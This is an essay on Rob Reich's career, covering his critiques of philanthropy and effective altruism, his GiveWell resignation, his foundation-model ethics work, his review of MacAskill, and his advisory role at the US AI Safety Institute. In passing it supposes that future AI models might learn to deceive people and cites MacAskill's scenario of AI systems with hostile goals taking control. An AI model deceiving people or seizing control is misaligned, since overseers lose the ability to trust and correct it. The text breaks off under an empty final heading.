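# Rob Reich: from critic of Silicon Valley and effective altruism to adviser at the US AI Safety Institute

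## Philanthropy, GiveWell and Big Tech: Reich's work up to 2021

Rob Reich is an American political theorist at Stanford University who writes about education, philanthropy and the governance of technology. From April 2024 to January 2025 he was a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after October 2023 to develop and run safety tests of the most capable AI models. People often mistake him for Robert Reich, the former Labor Secretary, who is no relation, and RealClearPolicy's *Does Philanthropy Subvert Democracy?* (2019) warns against the mix-up. The distinction matters here because the former secretary has published his own attack on effective altruism, the movement that Rob Reich has both served and criticised.

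Reich earned a philosophy degree at Yale in 1991. He taught sixth grade in Houston before graduate school, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a Stanford graduate scholarship programme. He finished a doctorate in education at Stanford in 1998 and joined the faculty the same year. In his early writing, he examined how far the state may shape a child's education and argued for regulating homeschooling. His interests later shifted, and according to his curriculum vitae (Reich, 2026), he co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society from 2008, ran its Center for Ethics in Society from 2015, and became an associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in 2018.

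### The terms of the dispute

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022) traces the name to a small group of philosophers and charity workers at Oxford in 2011. It also gives the definition proposed for academic use in 2018 by William MacAskill, the group's head, whose work Reich later reviewed. MacAskill defined EA as research into how a given amount of resources can do the most good, together with action on the findings. He provisionally took "good" to mean everyone's welfare, counted impartially. His definition does not require anyone to make sacrifices, and it leaves open who should have a say in how donors spend their money.

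Some effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. "Strong" longtermists consider it the top priority. Both groups have reason to worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk covers very large harms that may fall short of that, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

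People who worry about AI disagree over which harms should come first. Some stress harms the technology already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans, surveillance, lost work and false information. They suspect that talk of extinction flatters AI companies and distracts regulators from the people AI is hurting now. Others answer that nobody can undo an extinction, so safeguards have to exist before the systems that need them. Someone can consistently believe that present harms are serious and that catastrophe is possible, but advocates for the two concerns compete for money, staff and legislators' attention, which has kept the disagreement going.

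### Giving as a form of power

Reich came to these questions through his work on charity. He published *Just Giving: Why Philanthropy Is Failing Democracy and How It Can Do Better* in November 2018. According to the summary on his Stanford University page, the book starts from the claim that big philanthropy converts private assets into public influence. A donor who pays for new schools, for example, also decides what kind of schools they will be, without a vote by the families who use them.

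Three features of foundations make this power hard to reconcile with democracy. Foundations are accountable to almost nobody, because the public can't vote them out as it can an official or take its business elsewhere as it can with a company. They can also last forever, bound by their founders' wishes long after the founders die. And the public subsidizes them through lost tax revenue. In 2018, when the top federal income tax rate was 37 percent, a donor who deducted a $1 million gift could save up to $370,000 in tax, while the donor alone chose where the full $1 million went. Reich also criticizes ordinary giving, which he says does surprisingly little for people in need and sometimes makes inequality worse.

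Reich thinks the power of foundations needs justifying even if they often spend well, perhaps better than governments do. In an interview with Alliance magazine, he described the claim that philanthropy can be smarter than an inefficient bureaucratic state as an attempt to bypass democratic governance. Good results show that a donor is competent, but they don't give the donor authority over other people, just as a resident who would run the city better than the mayor doesn't thereby become mayor. The question of legitimacy (who may decide, and who can hold them to account) therefore remains even if every grant succeeds.

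Larry Kramer, the president of the Hewlett Foundation, suggested in a 2013 *Boston Review* forum on Reich's essay "What Are Foundations For?" that public opinion could serve as a check on foundations. In his reply, *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich agreed that reputation can hold a foundation to account, but he did not welcome this. A foundation that guards its reputation will avoid failure, and he wanted foundations to risk failing. He preferred that they commit to spending all their assets, as the Gates Foundation has.

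That answer reflects the constructive half of Reich's theory, which is easy to overlook. RealClearPolicy described Reich as believing that modern philanthropy is a disease in the democratic body politic, and tied his book to that year's college admissions scandal. Yet he has never proposed abolishing foundations. In an extract from the 2013 essay, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he says there is a case for foundations that makes them supportive of democracy, and gives two arguments for it. The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken government orthodoxy by spreading out decisions about which public goods to fund. The discovery argument is that they can try social policies that companies and elected officials would find too slow or too risky.

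The extra voices in the pluralism argument all belong to the rich, as Reich admitted. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a response from the same forum, quotes him as writing, "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise." The response grants only that pluralism and discovery may reduce the harm somewhat. In 2016, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich emphasised discovery. He takes a similar line in his summary of *Just Giving*, where he argues that mass giving by ordinary people should decentralise power over goods such as the arts, education and science, and that foundations should pay for long experiments.

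Discovery is the better of the two arguments because it makes use of foundations' defects. An official who faces an election in two years has little reason to fund a preschool trial that won't produce results for twenty. A foundation can fund the trial and survive the embarrassment if the programme fails, and a government can adopt the programme if it works. But the argument justifies only foundations that behave this way, and Reich's own remarks about reputation suggest that established ones often won't. He therefore wanted rules as well as persuasion. In a 2019 article, which Giving Compass summarised for donors, he recommended time limits on foundations and peer review of their work.

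### Does effective altruism have a politics?

Effective altruists judge giving by its results, so Reich's distinction between results and legitimacy applies directly to them. He took up effective altruism in July 2015, when *Boston Review* published an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer with eleven replies. Singer opened with a former student who had chosen Wall Street over academia in order to give more to the poor than a professor could. *In The Boston Review*, a notice on the philanthropy history blog HistPhil, lists Reich among the respondents, alongside the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton. Reich titled his reply "Does Effective Altruism Have a Politics?"

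Singer took Reich to be asking whether effective altruists prefer technocracy, or rule by experts, to democracy. He replied that Jeremy Bentham and his utilitarian followers led the movement for democratic reform in Britain because democracy helps to bring a government's interests into line with those of the governed. He added that effective altruists have no agreed position on whether democracy also has value in itself, and supposed that some think it does and others do not.

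This concedes a good deal. Bentham's record shows that people who care only about consequences can have strong reasons to support democracy, but those reasons hold only as long as democracy produces good results. Someone who values it purely as an instrument would have to give it up if experts reliably did better. Singer's main defence against his other critics doesn't help either. When they said that political reform would do more for the poor than charity, he answered that effective altruists would adopt any strategy that proved more effective. That is a fair reply to a complaint about effectiveness, but evidence that decisions were good cannot settle a complaint about who gets to make them.

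Lechterman (2020) pressed the point harder in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, arguing that free health programmes from abroad can relieve governments of the pressure to build their own and expose the communities that receive them to objectionable forms of control. He developed the article at the Stanford ethics centre that Reich directed, and thanked Reich for comments. Lechterman did not think that switching from aid to political advocacy would fix these problems, because more political spending by the affluent can drown out everyone else, and methods suited to trials of bed nets carry over badly to institutional reform. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, maintains that the prevailing political critiques are mistaken, including the charge that effective altruists neglect the root causes of suffering.

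### On GiveWell's board

Reich was already on the board of GiveWell, one of the movement's central institutions, when he wrote his reply to Singer. He joined in 2013 and stayed for more than five years. GiveWell researches charities and recommends a few that seem to do an unusual amount of good per dollar, such as those that supply malaria nets, deworming pills or cash to very poor households. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, also sat on the board. In the 2015 exchange, Singer named Karnofsky as someone who values justice only as a means to other ends.

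The organisation grew quickly in that time. In his resignation letter, which GiveWell (2019) posted at his request, Reich wrote that the money it tracked to its top charities rose from $17.4 million in 2013 to $117.5 million in 2017. GiveWell also incubated the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that became a large funder of work on AI risk, and then spun it out as a separate entity. Reich described this as a complicated transaction in which a nonprofit created a for-profit.

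Reich wrote his resignation letter to Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's executive director, on February 4, 2019, less than three months after *Just Giving* appeared. He was leaving partly because new professional duties needed his time, and partly because he thought board members should rotate after about five years. His third reason was that GiveWell's leaders did not, in his view, take the board's role in governance seriously enough. He wrote that the board's meetings were too often "nothing more than the performance of meeting legal obligations." He argued that an organisation moving more than $110 million a year needed much closer oversight, and that its leaders should welcome this as a source of varied advice on strategy. He thought the recent decisions to shrink the board were a mistake.

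In the letter, Reich objected to weak oversight of people who direct a great deal of money. *Just Giving* makes recognisably the same complaint, but here he applied it to an organisation he admired. He was not breaking with effective altruism. He wrote that he was "just as passionate as ever" about GiveWell's mission and called it a privilege to have watched effective altruism grow in influence. He also credited his colleagues with hearing him out and with real improvements, including a yearly in-person meeting and subcommittees for reporting and auditing.

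Brigid Slipka and Tom Rutledge resigned too, after further talks with management about a smaller board. Hassenfeld thanked all three and defended the cut from eight members to five. He agreed that GiveWell needed a board with a serious role in governance, but after consulting staff, board members and his counterparts at other nonprofits, he concluded that a smaller group would be more focused and engaged. He acknowledged room for disagreement and said the board would revisit the decision and might expand again.

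A small board can supervise better than a large one whose members rarely attend, and Reich mentioned efforts to improve attendance. His worry about varied advice is harder to dismiss, given who was left. GiveWell's *Changes in Board Membership (April 2019)* (2019) names the five remaining members as Tim Ogden, Cari Tuna, Karnofsky, Julia Wise and Hassenfeld. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell, and Tuna was one of the main donors behind Open Philanthropy. Wise was a well-known effective altruist whom Singer had quoted in 2015 on how she and her husband gave away half their income. Hassenfeld does not say in his letter how such a board would bring in outside views.

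### The optimization mindset

Reich next criticized the technology industry, which had supplied many of the fortunes that big philanthropy spends. He wrote *System Error: Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot* (2021) with his Stanford colleagues Mehran Sahami, a computer scientist and early Google engineer, and Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist who had served in the Obama administration. The three had created a popular course on technology and ethics because they were uneasy about the values they saw among Stanford students.

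The book blames what it calls the optimization mindset. Engineers learn to choose a goal, find a way to measure it and push the measurement as high as it will go. That works well for many technical problems. The book argues that it goes wrong in society at large because optimizers fail to measure everything that matters, and because a company's chosen goal replaces values that citizens might have chosen democratically. Once a product reaches enormous scale, the company has in effect imposed its values on everyone else.

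Suppose a video site wants to give people what they enjoy. Enjoyment is hard to measure, so the engineers use minutes watched instead and build a system that recommends whatever raises that number. Alarming and false videos hold attention, so the system recommends more of them. Nobody at the company meant to misinform anyone, but the measure left out accuracy. With a hundred million users, the choice of measure becomes a decision about what a society knows, though no legislature debated it.

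The book adds to its argument about optimisation an argument about speed, which gave the *Atlantic* excerpt its title, "Democracy Is Losing Its Race With Disruption." A start-up can spread a product across a country before legislators understand it, and by then users depend on it and the company can afford lobbyists. The book blames engineers, but also the venture capitalists who fund them, the politicians who give them free rein, and the rest of us for accepting a future that technologists designed. It proposes bringing technologists' power under democratic control.

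In Reich's summary of the book, AI is one part of this larger story. He mentions biased algorithms and job-displacing robots, and he blames optimisation for discrimination, lost privacy, displaced workers and polluted information. These are present harms of AI or its near-term economic effects, and he does not mention extinction or mass-casualty attacks. But the objection to letting companies choose society's goals does not depend on the size of the harm, and it would apply at least as strongly to a company whose product might cause a catastrophe.

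## What Reich said about AI risk and longtermism before the appointment, 2021 to early 2024

In August 2021, around the time *System Error* appeared, Reich contributed to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long report on the kind of AI model that now dominates the field. The report gave the name "foundation model" to any model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a leading example. More than a hundred people worked on the report and, according to the introduction, not all of them share every view in it. Each of the 26 sections lists its own authors, and Reich is the last of nine listed for "Ethics of scale." A different section covers AI safety, including the worry that future models might learn to deceive people, so the report as a whole is poor evidence of what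 Reich thought about such dangers.

Reich and his eight co-authors worried about everyone relying on the same few models. If twenty employers each screen job applicants by their own method, someone whom one employer rejects unfairly can still apply to the other nineteen. If all twenty adapt the same foundation model, a quirk in it can lead all of them to reject the same person. They called this homogenization. They also feared that the cost of computing power would leave the best models to well-funded start-ups, tech giants and governments, and that public agencies would hand decisions over to the companies that supply them. Reich had made a similar complaint about philanthropists, whose wealth gives them authority nobody voted to give them.

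The co-authors also considered when developers should refuse to build a model. The usual excuse for building it is that somebody else will do so anyway, and probably do it worse. They replied that comparing outcomes leaves out integrity, because people care whether they themselves build the bad model. But they conceded that when one company builds a model, its rivals feel pressure to follow, and they concluded that the profession needs a shared code. AI had little comparable to medicine's oaths, drug regulators and ethics boards.

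They favored fairly wide release of models. They reasoned that a state that wants AI for cyberwarfare can probably build its own, so holding a model back mainly stops weaker actors who would use it for spam, fake reviews or cheating on tests. They thought the benefit of letting many outsiders probe a model outweighed the harm from such misuse.

In May 2022, three of the nine, Kathleen Creel, Rishi Bommasani and Reich, returned to the question with the computer scientist Percy Liang and took a more cautious line. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), they warned that a single actor could do significant harm to society by releasing an unsafe, powerful technology. They accepted that the models of the day might not justify limits on release. But they thought models might be unrecognizable five years later,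 so they wanted the field to decide "not based on what exists but what could exist in the future."

They proposed a board to review researchers' requests to study AI models. A developer would announce which models were open for study, and a researcher would apply with a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess the application, and the board would make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board if it did so publicly. The board could therefore embarrass a developer but not block its decision. The proposal covered only researchers' access, not product launches such as ChatGPT's six months later.

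### The comparison with gene editing

Reich's favorite model for AI ethics came from biology. Stanford News (2019) described a dinner he hosted for Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The two scientists found that they had similar ethical worries, and Reich invited them to continue the conversation in public. In May 2022 he gave a talk on CRISPR and AI at a GoldLab Foundation symposium. According to his abstract, he put his hopes in professional norms because technology was accelerating, which made democratic regulation less likely to be adequate.

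In an interview HAI published on June 22, 2022, Reich said AI science was "like a late-stage teenager, newly aware of its extraordinary powers" but without the developed frontal cortex that might restrain it. He said people with computer science degrees had become socially powerful only in the 2000s, and the profession's ethics had not caught up.

Doudna, by contrast, woke from a nightmare and asked what would happen if Hitler had CRISPR. She helped bring together biomedical researchers and their professional societies, who adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher later edited embryos anyway, other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and journals refused his work. China eventually sent him to prison. Reich thought almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom the profession had ostracized over a model. As an example of work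 that deserved it, he gave a model that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime, which he likened to phrenology.

Reich was already trying to set a precedent. According to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, he and Liang circulated a statement on June 21, the day before the interview appeared, condemning a model called GPT-4chan. Its creator, Yannic Kilcher, had trained it on more than three million threads from a message board full of racist abuse, then used it to post over 30,000 messages there without disclosing that a bot wrote them. Hundreds of people signed the statement, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta.

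Reich did not think censure would be enough, and in the interview he asked for auditing agencies, watchdog groups that could hold companies to account, and review boards like those that approve research on human subjects. Developers would have to show that a model carried minimal risk of bias before deploying it, much as builders assess a project's effect on endangered species. He also wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, to examine AI hiring tools.

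This seems to conflict with a talk Reich gave at Stanford in spring 2022, which Brent Orrell reported on that May in The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*. According to Orrell, Reich called government regulation premature because nobody had yet done the ethical thinking lawmakers would need to decide what to require. Perhaps he meant new laws written for AI, whereas the employment commission could act under existing laws.

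The CRISPR comparison gets weaker as the stakes rise. A researcher broke the moratorium, and his colleagues punished him only afterwards. That may deter the next offender, but it doesn't help against a harm that nobody survives. Biologists also depend on journals and conferences for their careers, whereas an AI company can do well without either as long as it has customers.

The harms Reich named in the interview were mostly bias against marginalized groups, loss of privacy, and surveillance. He didn't mention extinction or AI systems escaping human control. He complained that developers could share models openly with "other potential bad actors," and a story about Hitler and gene editing suggests he was also thinking about large-scale misuse. The interviewer had asked about a professional code, not about extinction or loss of control, so Reich's silence on those two risks is weak evidence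 that he dismissed them.

### The review of *What We Owe the Future*

Reich wrote directly about human extinction in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for the journal *Democracy*. He wrote it with Lorenzo Manuali, a pre-doctoral fellow at Stanford's ethics center. Reich and Manuali call Sam Bankman-Fried a "fallen crypto billionaire," so the review came out after his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. MacAskill had until recently helped run Bankman-Fried's charitable fund.

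MacAskill argues for longtermism in three steps: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. Reich and Manuali accept the first two. MacAskill illustrates the second with stick figures that each represent ten billion people. Ten figures represent everyone who has ever lived, and future people might fill 20,000 pages.

The third step is harder, since people struggle to predict the effects of their actions even a year ahead. MacAskill answers that history is contingent, meaning that it could have gone otherwise and that a few people sometimes redirect it. He credits abolitionists' moral arguments, more than economic forces, with ending slavery in the British Empire. Reich and Manuali note that contingency alone doesn't show that people can steer history, because its path may simply be random.

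MacAskill therefore looks for actions with very high expected value, which is roughly the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor could spend $1 million on bed nets, which save one life for every $5,000, or on AI safety, where it would lower the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. The nets would save 200 people. If the future could hold a hundred trillion people, the expected gain from AI safety is a million lives, 5,000 times as many. But nobody can measure a change of one in a hundred million. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the expected gain falls to 100 lives, half as many as the nets would save.

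MacAskill applies this reasoning to extinction from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and to what he calls value lock-in. He thinks moral values can still change today but might become permanent, for instance if powerful AI systems with goals hostile to ours took control. He also worries about a collapse of civilization, and wants humanity to leave enough fossil fuel in the ground for survivors to restart the Industrial Revolution.

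Reich and Manuali object that longtermism is either radical or redundant. The radical version is strong longtermism, which MacAskill defended with the philosopher Hilary Greaves in a 2019 paper. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when deciding how to act, we can often start by ignoring all of an action's effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Short-run effects would "act as little more than tie-breakers." On this view, donors lose most of their reason to fund malaria nets and the rest of GiveWell's work. The book defends only the weaker version, that the long-term future is one key priority among others. Reich and Manuali reply that this version is redundant because most people already care about future generations, as climate activism shows, and don't need a new philosophy to do so.

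### Is the weaker view redundant?

They are right about large risks. A $100 billion program that cut the chance of extinction over the next decade by one in ten thousand would save, in expectation, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $125,000 each. A rich country should consider that a bargain even if it ignores the distant future.

If the same program cuts the risk by only one in ten million, the cost rises to $125 million per life. A government that counts only people now alive should then spend the money elsewhere, while a longtermist might well continue the program. The two views also differ on lock-in, because a generation that is happy with its own values loses nothing by making them permanent, and the people who would lose haven't been born.

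So someone can give the far future more weight than most voters do without ignoring the next hundred years. But as Reich and Manuali complain, MacAskill doesn't specify in his book how much weight it should get. Calling it "one of the key moral priorities" could justify spending a hundredth of a budget or half of it.

Reich and Manuali offer less argument against strong longtermism than one might expect. They call it totalizing because it sweeps aside the interests of people now alive, and they say few would embrace it. A strong longtermist can answer that an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. The better objection is that its calculations depend on tiny probabilities nobody can check. Reich and Manuali come close to this objection when they remark on how hard prediction is, but they don't pursue it.

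Reich and Manuali's most personal charge is that MacAskill presented the mild version for the sake of "branding and PR concerns." Their main evidence is his 2019 post on an effective altruism forum. In it he listed three views that "longtermism" could describe and recommended using the term for the mildest, because most people would find that one attractive. He added that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if they accepted it. The critique also cites Émile P. Torres, a critic of the movement, on effective altruists' preoccupation with their image. Reich and Manuali conclude that the book hides its radical implications.

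The post shows that MacAskill considered marketing when deciding which idea should carry the name, but choosing an appealing name is different from misstating one's beliefs. He also sets out both versions in the book's appendix and says which one he is defending. Authors often argue from a modest premise when it is enough to support their conclusion, as Reich and Manuali do when they say that concern for people now alive already justifies the policies MacAskill wants.

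But the charge has some force. Readers persuaded by the mild version might give their money or careers to organizations whose leaders follow the strong one, and an appendix is an odd place to explain the difference. Reich had long held that people who direct large sums should answer to others for their choices, which is difficult if their supporters don't know what those choices are based on.

### What the review says about AI

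Reich and Manuali argued that longtermism is redundant because caring about the current generation and the near future is reason enough to act on existential threats. They counted AI among these threats, writing that advances in AI and bioengineering, together with climate change, "all . . . threaten humanity's very existence in some way." Although they rejected longtermism, they credited its supporters with usefully drawing attention to AI safety and extinction.

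The phrase "in some way" is vague. The review gives no probability and doesn't explain how AI might end humanity. It describes machines subjugating people, but only as MacAskill's example. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Reich cared only about present harms until he entered government. He had come to accept the danger as a reason for action, but he objected to a theory that would let it override every other concern.

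### After ChatGPT

According to his HAI profile, Reich published an opinion piece about AI writing tools on November 28, 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, he urged developers to agree on self-regulation.

The argument over extinction became much more public the following spring. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). In May, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is unclear whether Reich signed either text, and he doesn't appear to have commented publicly on them.

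The dispute had also reached his own university. A 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that GiveWell had incubated, gave Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a fellow at the university, more than $1.5 million to start a program on existential risk. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to work on the dangers of rogue AI. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked" and drawn away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that those harms also deserved a robust response, but that others had neglected the larger risks because they seemed speculative. The article doesn't mention Reich, but *Just Giving* was about this sort of case, in which a rich donor shapes a university's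 research agenda.

Reich spoke about AI on June 22, 2023, when he and Jeremy Weinstein discussed *System Error* at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. According to AEI's summary of the event, *System Error* (2023), they talked about misinformation, the concentration of power, and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agencies meant to restrain them. They were optimistic that technology could benefit humanity, and recommended norms of risk assessment and accountability. AEI later released the discussion as a podcast episode, *Does Big Tech Need a Reboot?* (2023), with links to the EU's AI Act and to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act before harm appears.

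AEI's *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023), a blog post by the hosts, is the clearest report of Reich's view on extinction that year. It describes Reich and Weinstein as "duly skeptical" of calls for pauses and of existential risk arguments "that posit science fiction-like dangers." This seems to contradict the review of MacAskill, but it deserves less weight than Reich's own published writing. The post paraphrases two people at once, gets Reich's first name wrong, and argues throughout against "AI doomers" and early regulation, which may have biased its account toward skepticism. Even if the paraphrase is fair, Reich could have doubted stories about rogue machines while worrying that people would use AI to cause a catastrophe. He could also have opposed a six-month pause and still wanted safety checks before release, as he had in 2022.

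## At the US AI Safety Institute, April 2024 to January 2025: the job and the reaction

In July 2023, a month after Reich's visit to AEI, the White House secured promises of such checks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI volunteered to test the security of new AI models before releasing them, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). By the autumn, 15 companies had made voluntary commitments. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the UK's summit on AI safety, announced the US AI Safety Institute.

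In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris warned that AI-designed bioweapons could endanger millions. She also asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his health plan isn't "existential for him," and she wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk." Under the plan in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would both evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on issues such as algorithmic discrimination and privacy. Reich could therefore join it without taking sides on whether present harms or catastrophic risks mattered more.

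Reich gave his fullest description of the institute in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk at the AI safety research group FAR.AI that March, two months after he left. He said the institute's main purpose was to design and run the tests that companies had already agreed to. He had no direct knowledge of the White House negotiations but doubted that they were difficult, because the arrangement suited the companies. A company whose model the government had tested could say it wasn't just judging its own work, and might be better protected against liability if something went wrong.

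### Little money and no power to compel

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Reich said that Congress never authorized or funded it, and that it lived on "couch change" from the department's budget. He was right about authorization. In August 2024, the Senate was still considering a bill to formally authorize the institute, according to Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024).

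He was wrong about funding, because the spending bill for fiscal year 2024 gave NIST up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators welcomed the money in Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). They said some of it would pay for experts in red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The bill was law by April, as the Federation of American Scientists (2024) noted in a letter supporting a further $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI.

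Still, the institute had little money for its task. Its British counterpart had a budget of about £50 million a year, or $65 million, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He gave the figure while interviewing Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

Kelly told him that the institute was not a regulator. She said other agencies already had authority over AI in lending and hiring, while her staff studied the underlying frontier models. The executive order did impose one reporting duty on companies. Any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times the computing used for the leading models of the day, had to tell the government about the model and its safety tests. But a different Commerce bureau ran that scheme and had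 not finished writing the rules in July 2024.

The institute tested AI models but did not certify them as safe. Reich often worried that people would mistake its tests for government approval. A model could pass a test of whether it helps with biological weapons and still give dangerous medical advice or reject job applicants unfairly.

Like the review board that Reich and his colleagues had proposed in 2022, the institute could only advise developers. It fell short of the democratic control over technologists that he had called for in *System Error*. He said that, as far as he knew, no company had abandoned the voluntary commitments by the time he left. This is only modest evidence that the commitments worked, since he also said that keeping them was in the companies' interest.

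### A philosopher on loan

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced five appointments on April 16, 2024. The best-known appointee was Paul Christiano, who had run an alignment team at OpenAI, working on the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would be head of AI safety and test frontier models for capabilities that threatened national security. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Quintero Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement.

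Reich became senior adviser to the institute. His formal duties included leading its engagement with civil society organizations, so that its work would reflect "the feedback and input of a diversity of stakeholders." He was not required to test models, and he told the FAR.AI audience that he was not a technical safety researcher.

Reich recalled being roughly the fifth person hired, on the same day as Christiano. (His memory for such details isn't perfect. He called Christiano the chief technology officer, a post Elham Tabassi held, and said his last day, January 17, was the day before the presidential inauguration, which took place on January 20.) During his sabbatical he worked full time for the government, on loan from Stanford. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Tethics & Chill's *Inside the Guardrails*, an announcement for a later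 event with Reich and Russell, names the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as the legal route for such loans.

Reich found it "rather strange" that universities and foundations can pay people who then work as full-time federal employees. He had written a book about how private wealth buys public influence. His own case was fairly mild, since Raimondo chose him and he answered to the government, but an agency that can't afford enough staff comes to depend on whoever pays for the people it borrows.

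### His reasons for joining

That April, Reich explained his decision in *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), an interview by Stanford Impact Labs, one of the two Stanford bodies that ran the program supporting his leave. He said many people believed governments had missed their chance to contain the problems of social media in the 2010s, including lost privacy, misinformation and child pornography, and that governments did not want to repeat the mistake. He also said AI models were improving rapidly although even their developers didn't understand them well, so the field needed "a science of AI safety."

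Reich complained that companies more or less made up their own procedures for red teaming. Two companies might each report that testers failed to get weapons instructions out of a model, when one had given three employees an afternoon and the other had given fifty biologists a month. The reports would look alike, but the biologists' failure would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't give out such instructions. Shared methods would let outsiders compare the results and repeat the tests.

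He wanted the tests to show whether someone could use a model to design a weapon of mass destruction or hack a company or government, and whether the model would amplify bias and discrimination. He didn't rank these concerns, and spoke of reducing "existing harms as well as emerging risks." His 2022 interview about AI ethics was mostly about bias, so the prominence of weapons was new. But the change may be partly due to the job he was describing, and he had already called AI a threat to humanity's existence in his review of MacAskill.

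In the Stanford Impact Labs interview, Reich said he expected AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of just answering questions. His example was an agent that plans a Mediterranean dinner for ten, buys the ingredients and has them delivered by Friday. He thought philosophers could help people think about living among machines that are no longer so obviously tools, but he didn't present such machines as a danger, and he didn't discuss extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

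He also recalled a remark by the philosopher John Rawls that a politician looks to the next election, a statesman to the next generation, and a political philosopher to the indefinite future. Reich hoped to bring that long view to the institute. This was consistent with his criticism of longtermism, because his disagreement with MacAskill had never been about whether future people count.

Reich had always wanted to work in the federal government, and after 25 years at Stanford he wanted to learn how another center of power operated. He recalled that at a staff retreat that summer, someone thanked the 20 or 25 people present for giving up higher salaries in industry. Reich objected that they were working in the legitimate institutions of a democracy on the most consequential technology of the century, and asked whether they would really have preferred to be at a start-up.

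### Law and professional norms

Reich prefers the term "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy" because it covers both the laws and regulations that governments make and can enforce, and the norms and technical standards that members of a profession develop and expect one another to follow.

Reich argued that legislators and engineers need each other, and used watermarking as an example. A legislature can require companies to mark AI-generated images, but legislators can't design a mark that survives cropping and compression, and nobody can enforce the law unless engineers agree on one. He thought AI researchers had weak professional norms compared with doctors, lawyers or the biologists who restrained gene editing, and he hoped to use the institute as "a kind of bully pulpit" to help the field mature.

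The institute suited this purpose because it could write standards without having to impose them. In the CSIS interview, Allen suggested how voluntary guidance might still influence companies. A bank's chief technology officer could read the guidance and ask an AI supplier to show that it complied. Legislators could also adopt the standards later.

If a handful of AI companies employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, the profession's standards may end up being whatever suits those companies. Reich partly acknowledged this problem when he said that most of the technical experts work in companies. Doctors, by contrast, have professional bodies and licensing boards outside the hospitals that employ them.

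His work with civil society was a partial answer. He told Stanford Impact Labs that the institute should hear from groups such as nonprofits, universities, professional associations and interest groups, as well as from corporations and the experts they employ. The institute already had a consortium of more than 200 companies and organizations, which had grown to 280 by July. The consortium brought in other views, but being invited to comment gives people less power than a vote does. Reich had made this point about philanthropy for years, and it applies to the institute too.

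### The work, and Reich's part in it

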